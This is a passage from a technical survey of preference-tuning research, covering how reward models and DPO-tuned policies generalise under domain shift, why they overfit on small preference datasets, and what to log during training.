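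The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 with original labels got 79.3% of HelpSteer3 test pairs right. Its accuracy fell 18.4 points, to 61.0%, on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. A Llama model trained directly on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so about 6.7 points of the drop reflect a harder test and 11.7 reflect failed transfer. The datasets are very different, with preferred answers averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

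Weak labels reduced performance, and the drop was larger outside the training domain. They lowered the HelpSteer3 model's score by 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 and 6.6 on Anthropic Helpful, so a team that tested only on HelpSteer3 would have seen about half the drop that occurred on Anthropic Helpful.

Across all the transfers, models trained on weak labels in the source domain scored 6.4 points below models trained directly on the target dataset. With the original source labels, the gap was still 5.2 points, so better labels would have closed only 1.2 points, less than a fifth of it. The remaining 5.2 points overstate the loss of skill, because a model trained on the target dataset also learns the habits of its raters.

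Le and colleagues reduced the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points by penalising the model when its internal representations moved away from those of the pretrained model. In one transfer, however, the Qwen model trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of its own small teacher.

### Implicit and explicit rewards under shift

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. They trained both on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, and tested them on the training source and five other datasets.

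On held-out pairs from the training source, the implicit and explicit rewards were almost equally accurate, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% across the nine combinations of model and training set. On the other datasets, the implicit reward averaged 63.5% and the explicit one 66.3%, and the explicit one was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons.

Testing only on data from the training source can lead to choosing the wrong model. With Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward scored 75.3% on HH-RLHF, against 71.7% for the explicit reward model, but on other datasets it scored 66.3% against 68.3%. The explicit model did not always do better on new data. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena and tested on Nectar, another collection of chat comparisons, the implicit reward was one point ahead. When the training set was HH-RLHF, it was five points behind on Nectar.

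Switching to another dataset usually changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed each separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles judged by the same raters. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but generated new answers with Llama 3 8B models, one of them already tuned by repeated rounds of DPO, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The explicit reward model did better in both cases. The second experiment resembles testing on the policy's own answers, although a different model wrote them.

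The difference also affected later tuning. In iterative DPO, the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. Two rounds of this from the same DPO model raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on Alpaca Eval from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, and to 11.1% with the implicit reward. That comparison used only Gemma 2B, and the experiments don't establish why the implicit reward transfers less well. Lin and colleagues cite one conjecture, that learning to write good answers is harder than learning to tell good answers from bad ones.

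### Tuned policies in a new domain

Researchers have also tested the tuned policy's outputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised fine-tuning, especially when the inputs differed more from the training data, but it produced much less varied answers.

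Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, widened the comparison to five preference objectives. Besides DPO and PPO they tested three others:

- **KTO** learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable.
- **ORPO** adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.
- **GRPO** is a relative of PPO that scores each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt.

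The experiments started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B and covered three domain shifts: from Reddit posts to news articles for summarisation, from engineering to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence for safety.

For the first two, GPT-5 nano judged whether the model's answer beat a human-written one, and the win rate is how often it did. The generalisation gap is the win rate in the source domain minus the win rate in the target domain. The table shows summarisation results for Llama tuned only on Reddit data.

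| Tuning on Reddit | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| KTO, no supervised stage | 79.0 | 41.0 | 38.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods which learn from a fixed set of pairs, such as DPO, specialise too much in the source domain, and that GRPO avoids this. The gap between Reddit and news scores is weaker evidence for this than it seems. DPO and GRPO do about equally well on news, and DPO's gap is 28 points larger because it does much better on Reddit, which is no disadvantage to someone who wants news summaries. The evidence against KTO and ORPO is stronger, because their news scores are also low.

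The base model already had a 29-point gap between Reddit and news, so much of DPO's gap was there before any tuning. DPO raised the win rate by 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news, which widened the gap by less than three points. A negative gap isn't necessarily a good sign. PPO did better on news than on Reddit partly because it lowered the Reddit score from the supervised model's 59.6.

A model can also have a small gap while scoring poorly in both domains. On the safety task, the score is the share of answers that a moderation system does not flag. Llama tuned with GRPO on cybercrime comparisons scored 43.9 on cybercrime and 39.5 on violence, a gap of only 4.4 points, but more than half its answers in each domain were flagged. On summarisation, the OLMo base model had a gap of 2.6 points with win rates of about 40%, while one DPO version had a gap of 20.9 points and won 66.9% of comparisons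 on news. A useful report therefore gives the scores in both domains and the untuned model's scores.

A test of transfer can also miss a failure if the judge doesn't account for what the new domain requires. On the cooking questions, almost every method had a gap near zero, but models tuned on engineering answers tended to write like engineers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one DPO model explained how they soak up fat and stop the pan from smoking and burning. The standard judge counted such answers as helpful. A second judge, told to penalise answers in the wrong style for the domain, lowered this model's win rate from 61.5% to 57.6%.

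### Synthetic labels and narrower outputs

When the target domain has prompts but no preference labels, a team can create the labels. Karouzos and colleagues did this with pseudo-labelling. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer each target prompt, then labelled its answer as preferred and the dataset's existing human-written answer as rejected. No rater or judge checked whether the larger model's answer was better.

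With these pairs, DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%, and supervised tuning on the larger model's answers reached 83.4%. To test whether the gain came from the domain or from the quality of the larger model's answers, Karouzos and colleagues made synthetic pairs for Reddit posts in the same way. Those pairs raised DPO's win rate on news only to 62.9%, so most of the improvement came from having examples in the target domain.

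Text from the target domain helped even without preference labels. Adding human-written news summaries to the supervised stage raised the win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3%, about the same as DPO achieved with Reddit comparisons.

The high win rates after pseudo-labelling should be read with some caution. Every synthetic pair rewards the larger model's style over that of a human-written reference, and the test then counts how often the output beats such a reference. The judge was a different model, but it may also score that style higher.

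The outputs also became much more alike. The researchers used Kirk and colleagues' method, drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the summaries' meaning, so zero means that all 16 summaries have the same meaning. Diversity was 0.46 after supervised tuning on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit. With synthetic news pairs, it was 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed data, 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

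Some loss of variety is harmless in summarisation, since good summaries of one article should agree. But the models also wrote in the same way about different articles. Their summaries of pieces about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all described what "the article discusses" and what "the author" describes or advises. This template appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the larger model's 10.5%, compared with about 0.2% of human-written ones. A win rate computed one answer at a time can't reveal this repetition, because each summary is fluent by itself. To find it, a team can draw several answers per prompt and read answers to unrelated prompts side by side.

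DPO on synthetic pairs can also lower a model's safety score. On the safety task, OLMo scored 95.6 on violence after supervised tuning on synthetic answers, but DPO on the synthetic pairs then lowered the score to 63.1. KTO and ORPO did not cause this drop.

### Measuring coverage

These results all depend on how well the training pairs cover the test. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn coverage into a number they call connectivity:

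$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\,[f-g]}$$

$f$ and $g$ are two reward models of the kind the team is training, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores that $f$ gives to the two answers in a pair. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree on the training pairs, and the denominator measures how much they disagree about answers to the same prompt in the test distribution. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all $f$ and $g$. When it is near zero, two reward models can nearly agree on the training pairs but rank test answers differently.

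To illustrate with the ambiguity between accuracy and length, let $f$ give one point to an accurate answer and $g$ one point to a long one. In every training pair, exactly one answer is accurate and exactly one is long. If the accurate answer is the long one in 98% of pairs, $f$ and $g$ rank the answers differently in the other 2%, where $\Delta f - \Delta g$ is 2 or −2, so the numerator is 0.08. If half the test answers are accurate, half are long, and the two properties are independent, the denominator is 0.5. The ratio is then 0.16, so connectivity is at most 0.16. If the accurate answer were the short one in half the training pairs, the ratio for these two models would be 4, which is 25 times as high.

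Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average squared error in the learned score differences. If the model class is simple enough, the bound shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training pairs. Halving connectivity then has the same effect on the bound as cutting the dataset to a quarter. If connectivity is zero, the bound gives no guarantee at any dataset size. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, reach a similar conclusion for the tuned policy when the reward is linear. Their bound on the generalisation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but only under a condition on how well the data cover the relevant features. Both results are upper bounds, so the actual error may be much smaller.

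In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were. Connectivity was low when these answers were almost always bad or almost always good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This fits Zhao's warning about datasets in which every rejected answer is obviously bad.

They then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different real dataset. Each model was a linear scoring layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled so that a single standard applied. The margin in the table is the size of the difference between two answers' scores. When the margin is larger, small errors are less likely to reverse the order of the answers.

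| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

With dataset size held constant, the choice of data changed accuracy by 8 points. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling the dataset size for summarisation raised accuracy by 1.1 points. At that rate, an 8-point gain would take about seven doublings, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

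Connectivity helps to explain why SHP beat the two datasets with more safety comparisons despite its smaller margin. But PKU-SafeRLHF's accuracy was no worse than HH-RLHF's, even though its connectivity was lower and its margin slightly smaller. Four datasets are also too few to establish how well connectivity and margin together predict accuracy.

A team can calculate connectivity from the training pairs and a sample of test prompts and answers, without test labels, so it can serve as a cheap warning sign before the team pays for labels in a new domain. However, Pukdee and colleagues trained only the final layer in their real-data experiment, and full fine-tuning also changes the features used in the calculation.

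### When both size and domain vary

Most of these experiments keep the amount of training data fixed or use datasets that differ in much more than size, so they show the effect of shift but not whether it harms a model trained on 1,000 pairs more than one trained on 100,000.

Comparisons between existing datasets don't settle how the amount of preference data affects generalisation. Le and colleagues trained on about 6.5 times as many pairs from Anthropic Helpful as from HelpSteer3. With the original labels, the Llama model scored higher on UltraFeedback when trained on HelpSteer3 (73.5%) than on Anthropic Helpful (71.5%), but Qwen did better with the larger dataset (75.2%) than with HelpSteer3 (71.9%).

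Shen and colleagues varied the size of each dataset and found that more data sometimes lowered RewardBench scores. They recommend that publishers of preference datasets report how much the full set improves results over a 10% to 25% subset. The older *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons got only 61.9% right on the test set of Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation dataset. It attributes this to the two datasets expressing different preferences, and warns that a reward model may fail to learn the target preference even from many more samples that express a different one.

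Karouzos and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic data from the target domain. With a tenth of the synthetic news pairs, DPO's win rate on news was 77.1%, compared with 78.5% for the full set. Supervised tuning, KTO and ORPO did slightly better with a tenth of the pairs than with all of them. A small amount of data from the target domain can therefore work about as well as ten times more, at least when the model mainly has to learn a larger model's style. The experiment did not test human preferences about content, which may need more data.

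A team can study how dataset size affects accuracy on a new domain with little extra work. The models it trained for the learning curve already cover a range of dataset sizes, so it only needs to test them on labelled pairs from the new domain and plot a second curve. If accuracy rises with dataset size on both curves, more data of the same kind should help in both domains. If it rises only on the same-source curve, the next labels should come from the new domain.

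## How models overfit when preference pairs are few

When a model trains on only a few hundred or a few thousand preference pairs, part of its error comes from the loss function. Both the Bradley-Terry loss and the DPO loss treat a preference that one rater expressed once as certain. Conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the resulting overconfidence in a large dataset, but a small dataset may have no such labels, and longer training makes the model more overconfident.

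### One label for each pair

Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair of answers. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater picks the first answer. Their proof concerns true probabilities, but the same calculation holds when $p$ is the share of a pair's labels that favour the first answer. With one label, that share is always 0 or 1, so the best fit is an infinite gap, even if raters in general are almost evenly split.

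Take the pair on which 69% of raters choose Ramaphosa, so that the correct gap is 0.8. If training on a single label for Ramaphosa widens the gap to $m$, the expected loss on a new rater's label is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.31\,m$$

The expected loss on new labels is lowest, at 0.62, when the gap $m$ is 0.8. It passes 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers the same probability, at a gap of about 1.7, and reaches 1.56 at a gap of 5. The training loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. Accuracy on new labels stays at 69% because the model still ranks the same answer first.

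The result is worse if the only rater was one of the 31% who choose Zuma. A gap of 5 in the wrong direction then gives an expected loss of 3.46 and an accuracy of 31%.

A real reward model can't set each gap separately, because it scores all answers with the same weights. For a linear reward model, the gaps grow without limit only if some set of weights orders every training pair as labelled. Doubling those weights then doubles every gap and lowers the loss. The logistic regression on 4,096 features that Liu and colleagues describe can usually order a few hundred pairs as labelled. If the labels were purely random, Cover's theorem implies that suitable weights would exist less than half the time above about 8,200 pairs, twice the number of features. When no such weights exist, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, so the gaps stop growing. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes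 the features, so it can fit much larger datasets perfectly.

### Why the KL penalty does not stop DPO

DPO has the same problem, even though its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty. Let $h$ be the log-ratio margin, which measures how much tuning has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer and away from the other one:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

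The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the margin. For any positive $\beta$, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows and approaches zero only as $h$ goes to infinity. A smaller $\beta$ requires a larger margin for the same loss. For example, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 9.2 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 46 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

The penalty fails because the best policy under the original objective multiplies the reference odds by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, which is infinite for any $\beta$ when the gap is infinite. In the example with two answers, where the reference model gives Ramaphosa 0.3, moving all the probability to Ramaphosa takes the policy only 1.2 nats from the reference model. The penalty can never exceed $1.2\beta$, but the reward for moving has no upper limit.

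More labels on the same pair can restore a limit on the best margin. If 69 of 100 raters choose Ramaphosa, the best margin with $\beta$ at 0.5 is 1.6. If all 100 agree, it is infinite again. The problem comes from unanimous labels, which a small dataset produces by chance and a large one can contain because raters really do agree.

### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to handle preferences that are certain or nearly so. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their general objective, which is to maximise the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus a KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function.

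If Bradley-Terry holds, choosing the log-odds of the preference probability $p$ for $\Psi$ gives the same optimum as DPO. Log-odds rise from 2.2 at a probability of 0.9 to 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so a tiny increase in a probability already near 1 can justify a large move away from the reference model. IPO uses $p$ itself, which can't exceed 1.

The resulting loss on a single pair, in the form that *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives, is

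$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ sets the weight of the KL divergence penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The loss is zero at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises on either side. The table shows both losses as the margin grows on one label for Ramaphosa, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.5.

| Log-ratio margin | Probability of Ramaphosa | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
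| 1 | 0.54 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.371 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.127 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.007 | 81 |

IPO stops at a probability of 0.54, while DPO keeps moving towards 1. A smaller $\tau$ loosens IPO's limit. When $\tau$ is 0.1, the target margin is 5, and the single label raises the probability of Ramaphosa to 0.98.

IPO also has no way to detect an unrepresentative label. With many labels on this pair, 69% of them for Ramaphosa, the best IPO margin would be $(2 \times 0.69 - 1)/(2\tau)$, or 0.38. A single label for Ramaphosa gives a margin of 1, and a single label for Zuma gives −1, which lowers Ramaphosa from 0.30 to 0.14. The estimation error remains but is bounded. According to the survey, Azar and colleagues tested the two losses in a synthetic experiment with a small set of possible answers and found that DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO could avoid. This confirms the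 algebra, but training a language model on real pairs introduces more sources of error.

### Why reward models get worse after one epoch

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) tried to explain why a reward model's loss on unseen pairs can start to rise after a single epoch, as observed in the InstructGPT work. They reduced the problem to one prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once.

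The 1,000 comparisons between A and B give a precise estimate of the gap between them, but A and C are compared only once. Under Bradley-Terry, a rater prefers A to C with probability 0.73, so the single label favours C with probability 0.27. If it does, that one label out of 1,001 sends the fitted gap between A and C to minus infinity, and a policy tuned on these scores converges on C, which has a true reward of zero.

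Adding data does not necessarily remove this risk. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem with three answers in which the excess loss is arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. They make the rare comparison rarer as the dataset grows, so that it is still expected to occur once. It occurs exactly once about 37% of the time, and its label is then wrong 27% of the time, so the probability that it occurs once with the wrong label is about 0.1. Real datasets can grow in a similar way, because new prompts bring new kinds of answer that appear only a few times.

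Stopping early helps because rare answers have little effect at first. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, A would have about 731 wins and 269 losses against B, plus one loss to C, for a net of about 461. C would have a net of 1. The single comparison between A and C pushes C past A only after further steps.

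Something similar happens when a neural network is trained for several epochs. On fresh pairs like the Ramaphosa one, the updates balance once the gap reaches 0.8. The 69% of labels that agree with the model each widen the gap with a weight of 0.31, and the 31% that disagree each narrow it with a weight of 0.69. In a second epoch, the model sees the same labels again and can fit them using details of particular answers. The largest updates now come from the labels it got wrong, including those from raters in the minority.

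*Iterative data smoothing* changes the labels as training proceeds. After each epoch it replaces a label $y$, which starts at 1 or 0, with

$$(1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma\,\hat{p}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's current probability for the same preference and $\gamma$ is a step size. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.7 in their experiments with language models. If the model gives a preferred answer 0.6 after the first epoch, its label drops from 1 to 0.72, and the best gap for that pair drops from infinity to 0.94. If the model then gives it 0.65, the label falls to 0.67 and the best gap to 0.71.

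With suitable step sizes, the scores of frequently compared answers reach the right values before their labels have moved much. For rarely compared answers, the labels drift towards one half first, and the gap between their scores stays near zero. Almost every pair in a real dataset occurs only once, so whether a pair behaves as frequent or rare presumably depends on how often its features recur in other pairs. The method still needs a stopping rule, because in theory it settles only when every label is one half and every gap is zero.

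To test the method, Zhu and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, drawing labels at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. They trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two epochs, while with softened labels it kept falling until it levelled off. They also used PPO to tune a small policy against the reward-model checkpoints with the lowest evaluation loss. Even at its best checkpoint, the ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation within a few thousand steps, whereas the gold reward kept growing with softened labels. The simulated raters had random errors but no shared bias, so the experiment tests only the kind of error the method is designed to reduce.

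### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The margin can grow while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.3 to Ramaphosa, the preferred answer, 0.6 to Zuma and 0.1 to all other answers combined. During DPO, Ramaphosa falls to 0.15, Zuma falls to 0.03 and the other answers rise to 0.82. The margin is now 2.3 and, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.27, although the policy is half as likely to give the preferred answer. IPO would not prevent this either, because with a target margin of 2.3 its loss here would be zero.

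Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To test whether it occurs only with complicated datasets, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, the smallest dataset possible. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Before DPO, they fine-tuned each model to give the preferred answer.

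Each row shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
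| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can end up saying "Yes" because of how it represents words. Each token has a vector, and a DPO update on this pair moves the model's internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two vectors share, such as a negative meaning. The remainder may point towards unrelated or even opposite words, which then become more probable.

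For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that predicts the effect. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\langle H^{+}, H^{-} \rangle - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^2$$

$H^{+}$ is the sum of the model's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^{-}$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means the two answers have more similar representations, and the preferred answer is expected to lose more probability. A team can calculate the score before training with one pass over the data.

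A test of this prediction used subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on subsets with higher scores lowered the preferred answers' probability more, and training on the subsets with the lowest scores raised it. All the subsets were the same size, so the difference came from the pairs themselves. The amount of text the two answers shared did not predict the effect.

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took prompts with unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each from the model, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The drops on test prompts were similar.

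Scarcity doesn't seem to cause displacement. Displacement can happen with one pair, but Razin and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tajwar and colleagues in which more training samples made it worse. In the refusal experiment, a smaller dataset was safer. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. With more pairs than that, refusals fell again. A small dataset is still risky if a team trains on it for many epochs, because the loss never stops pushing the two answers in a pair apart. However, these experiments don't compare many passes over a few pairs with one pass over many.

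### DPO with 65 to 325 pairs

Few studies test DPO on datasets as small as a few hundred pairs. Feng and Yang (2026) did so in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. In every pair, Shakespeare's own continuation was the preferred answer and one of the model's was the rejected one. They measured quality by chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the short runs of characters in a continuation match those in the original.

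The first dataset had 97 pairs, all from poems the model had already seen in supervised fine-tuning. For the other two, Feng and Yang used half the poems for supervised fine-tuning and built pairs from the other half. Keeping one rejected continuation per poem gave 65 pairs, and keeping five gave 325.

| Pairs | Prompts | chrF before DPO | Best chrF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 |
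| 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.46 |

None of the gains is convincing. The largest, 0.28, equals the standard deviation of the supervised model's score across random seeds on only 12 held-out development poems. The 65 pairs raised the score to 41.74, almost exactly what supervised fine-tuning on all the poems achieved without pairs. A team with 65 excellent answers might therefore do just as well using them for supervised fine-tuning.

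With 325 pairs, no checkpoint beat the supervised model. Feng and Yang attribute this to the model repeatedly seeing the same 65 prompts with slightly different rejected answers. This is plausible, and it agrees with Hou and colleagues' experiments, in which new questions helped more than extra solutions. But five times as many pairs also meant about five times as many updates per epoch, and Feng and Yang did not run a comparison with 325 prompts.

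The study is weaker evidence about large models than its pair counts suggest, because GPT-2 is tiny and the DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model. Scarcity may not be the main reason for the small gains. On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, they had 283,000 training examples, and DPO raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%.

### Fewer assumptions need more labels

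A reward model scores each answer separately. A general preference model compares two answers and predicts which one a rater would choose, without scoring either. It can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. With few labels, this added flexibility can increase prediction error.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate the cost with $K$ answers to one prompt and $n$ labels on every possible pair. They assume that the true preferences do follow from scores. One estimator uses only the $n$ labels on a pair to estimate that pair's preference. The other first estimates a score for each answer from all its comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any preference probability is at most

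$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}$$

for the general estimator and the score-based one respectively. With 100 labels per pair and $\delta$ at 0.05, the bounds are 0.19 and 0.10 for ten answers, and 0.25 and 0.04 for a hundred. The ratio grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, because each score draws on $K-1$ comparisons.

These are upper bounds, so the actual errors could be closer together. The example also favours the score-based estimator by assuming that scores fit the raters' preferences. If they don't, that estimator has a systematic error that more labels won't remove. Still, a team with few labels has a reason to start with a reward model and move to a general preference model only if it has evidence that scores fit its raters badly.

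### Models that overfitted and still improved

Several teams have trained well past the point of overfitting and obtained better models. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's supervised models overfitted by validation loss after one epoch, but that more epochs still improved their reward-model scores and human ratings. This shows that validation loss can be a poor guide to the quality of a model's output, but it isn't evidence about preference pairs, because those models were trained to imitate written answers.

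In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback, using one preference pair for each of 64,000 prompts and setting $\beta$ to 0.1. After one epoch, the model ranked every training pair correctly. This did not harm its results on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, two tests of chat quality, and the strongest model was trained for three epochs.

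In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) drew answers from their own 7-billion-parameter model, chose the two most different ones for each prompt, and kept only pairs on which three raters agreed. After six epochs of DPO on about 11,000 such pairs, the model beat the supervised model 64 to 36 in side-by-side comparisons and did not get worse on any of ten types of task. Two epochs on about 380,000 pairs, selected from existing datasets because their answers looked typical of the model, gave the same 64 to 36 score.

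This is consistent with the mathematics, which describes where training would end if it never stopped. Kutalev and Markoff stopped early. Their run on 11,000 pairs made about 260 updates (six epochs in batches of 256), and their run on 380,000 pairs made about 3,000 updates at a tenth of the learning rate. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, is nearly the same for both runs. Kutalev and Markoff also discarded checkpoints that had become worse on standard benchmarks.

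Their labels were unusually reliable as well. If 69% of raters prefer one answer and three raters judge independently, all three agree 36% of the time, and only 8% of those unanimous labels go against the majority, compared with 31% of single labels. Pairing very different answers should also have made likelihood displacement less likely. The result shows that 11,000 carefully chosen pairs can be enough, though 11,000 ordinary pairs might not be.

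Early stopping is a less likely explanation for the *Zephyr* result, because training ran for about 6,000 updates at a higher learning rate. But 64,000 prompts is not a small dataset, and the margins could still be small, since perfect training accuracy shows only that they all have the right sign. GPT-4 also rated the answers in UltraFeedback and judged both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so a model that had learned GPT-4's rating habits in detail would do well on those tests.

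A model can also have a high loss on unseen data while ranking most examples correctly. In Feng and Yang's question-matching task, a classifier trained on 2,830 examples for 40 epochs had a loss of 0.033 on the training data and 0.770 on unseen data. It classified 78.7% of unseen examples correctly, but it was so overconfident when wrong that its loss was worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels equal probability.

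Such overconfidence may do no harm when a reward model is used. Doubling every score doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects, and in PPO it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Overconfidence does harm when the gaps between scores grow unevenly, as with the rare answer in Zhu and colleagues' example. A DPO policy can be harmed even when the gaps grow evenly, because a larger margin directly changes its output.

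Overfitting should therefore do the most damage when a team trains for many epochs at a large learning rate on pairs that have closely matched answers and were labelled by one rater. One could test this directly by training one policy on 1,000 such pairs and another on 1,000 pairs with clearly different answers and unanimous labels, for the same number of updates, and comparing their outputs.

### What to log during training

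On a small dataset, an epoch can be over in a few updates, so a team should log by update rather than by epoch.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss and accuracy | Loss rises while accuracy stays level | Gaps are too large, but their order is mostly intact |
| Validation loss and accuracy | Loss rises and accuracy falls | The model is fitting labels that don't carry over |
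| Average margin on training and validation pairs | Only the training margin keeps growing | The model is memorising particular pairs |
| Log-probability of preferred and rejected answers, separately | Both fall | Likelihood displacement |
| KL divergence on the policy's own answers | It rises while validation accuracy stays level | The policy is drifting without learning more about preferences |
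| Win rate on unseen prompts | It falls | The tuning is now doing harm |

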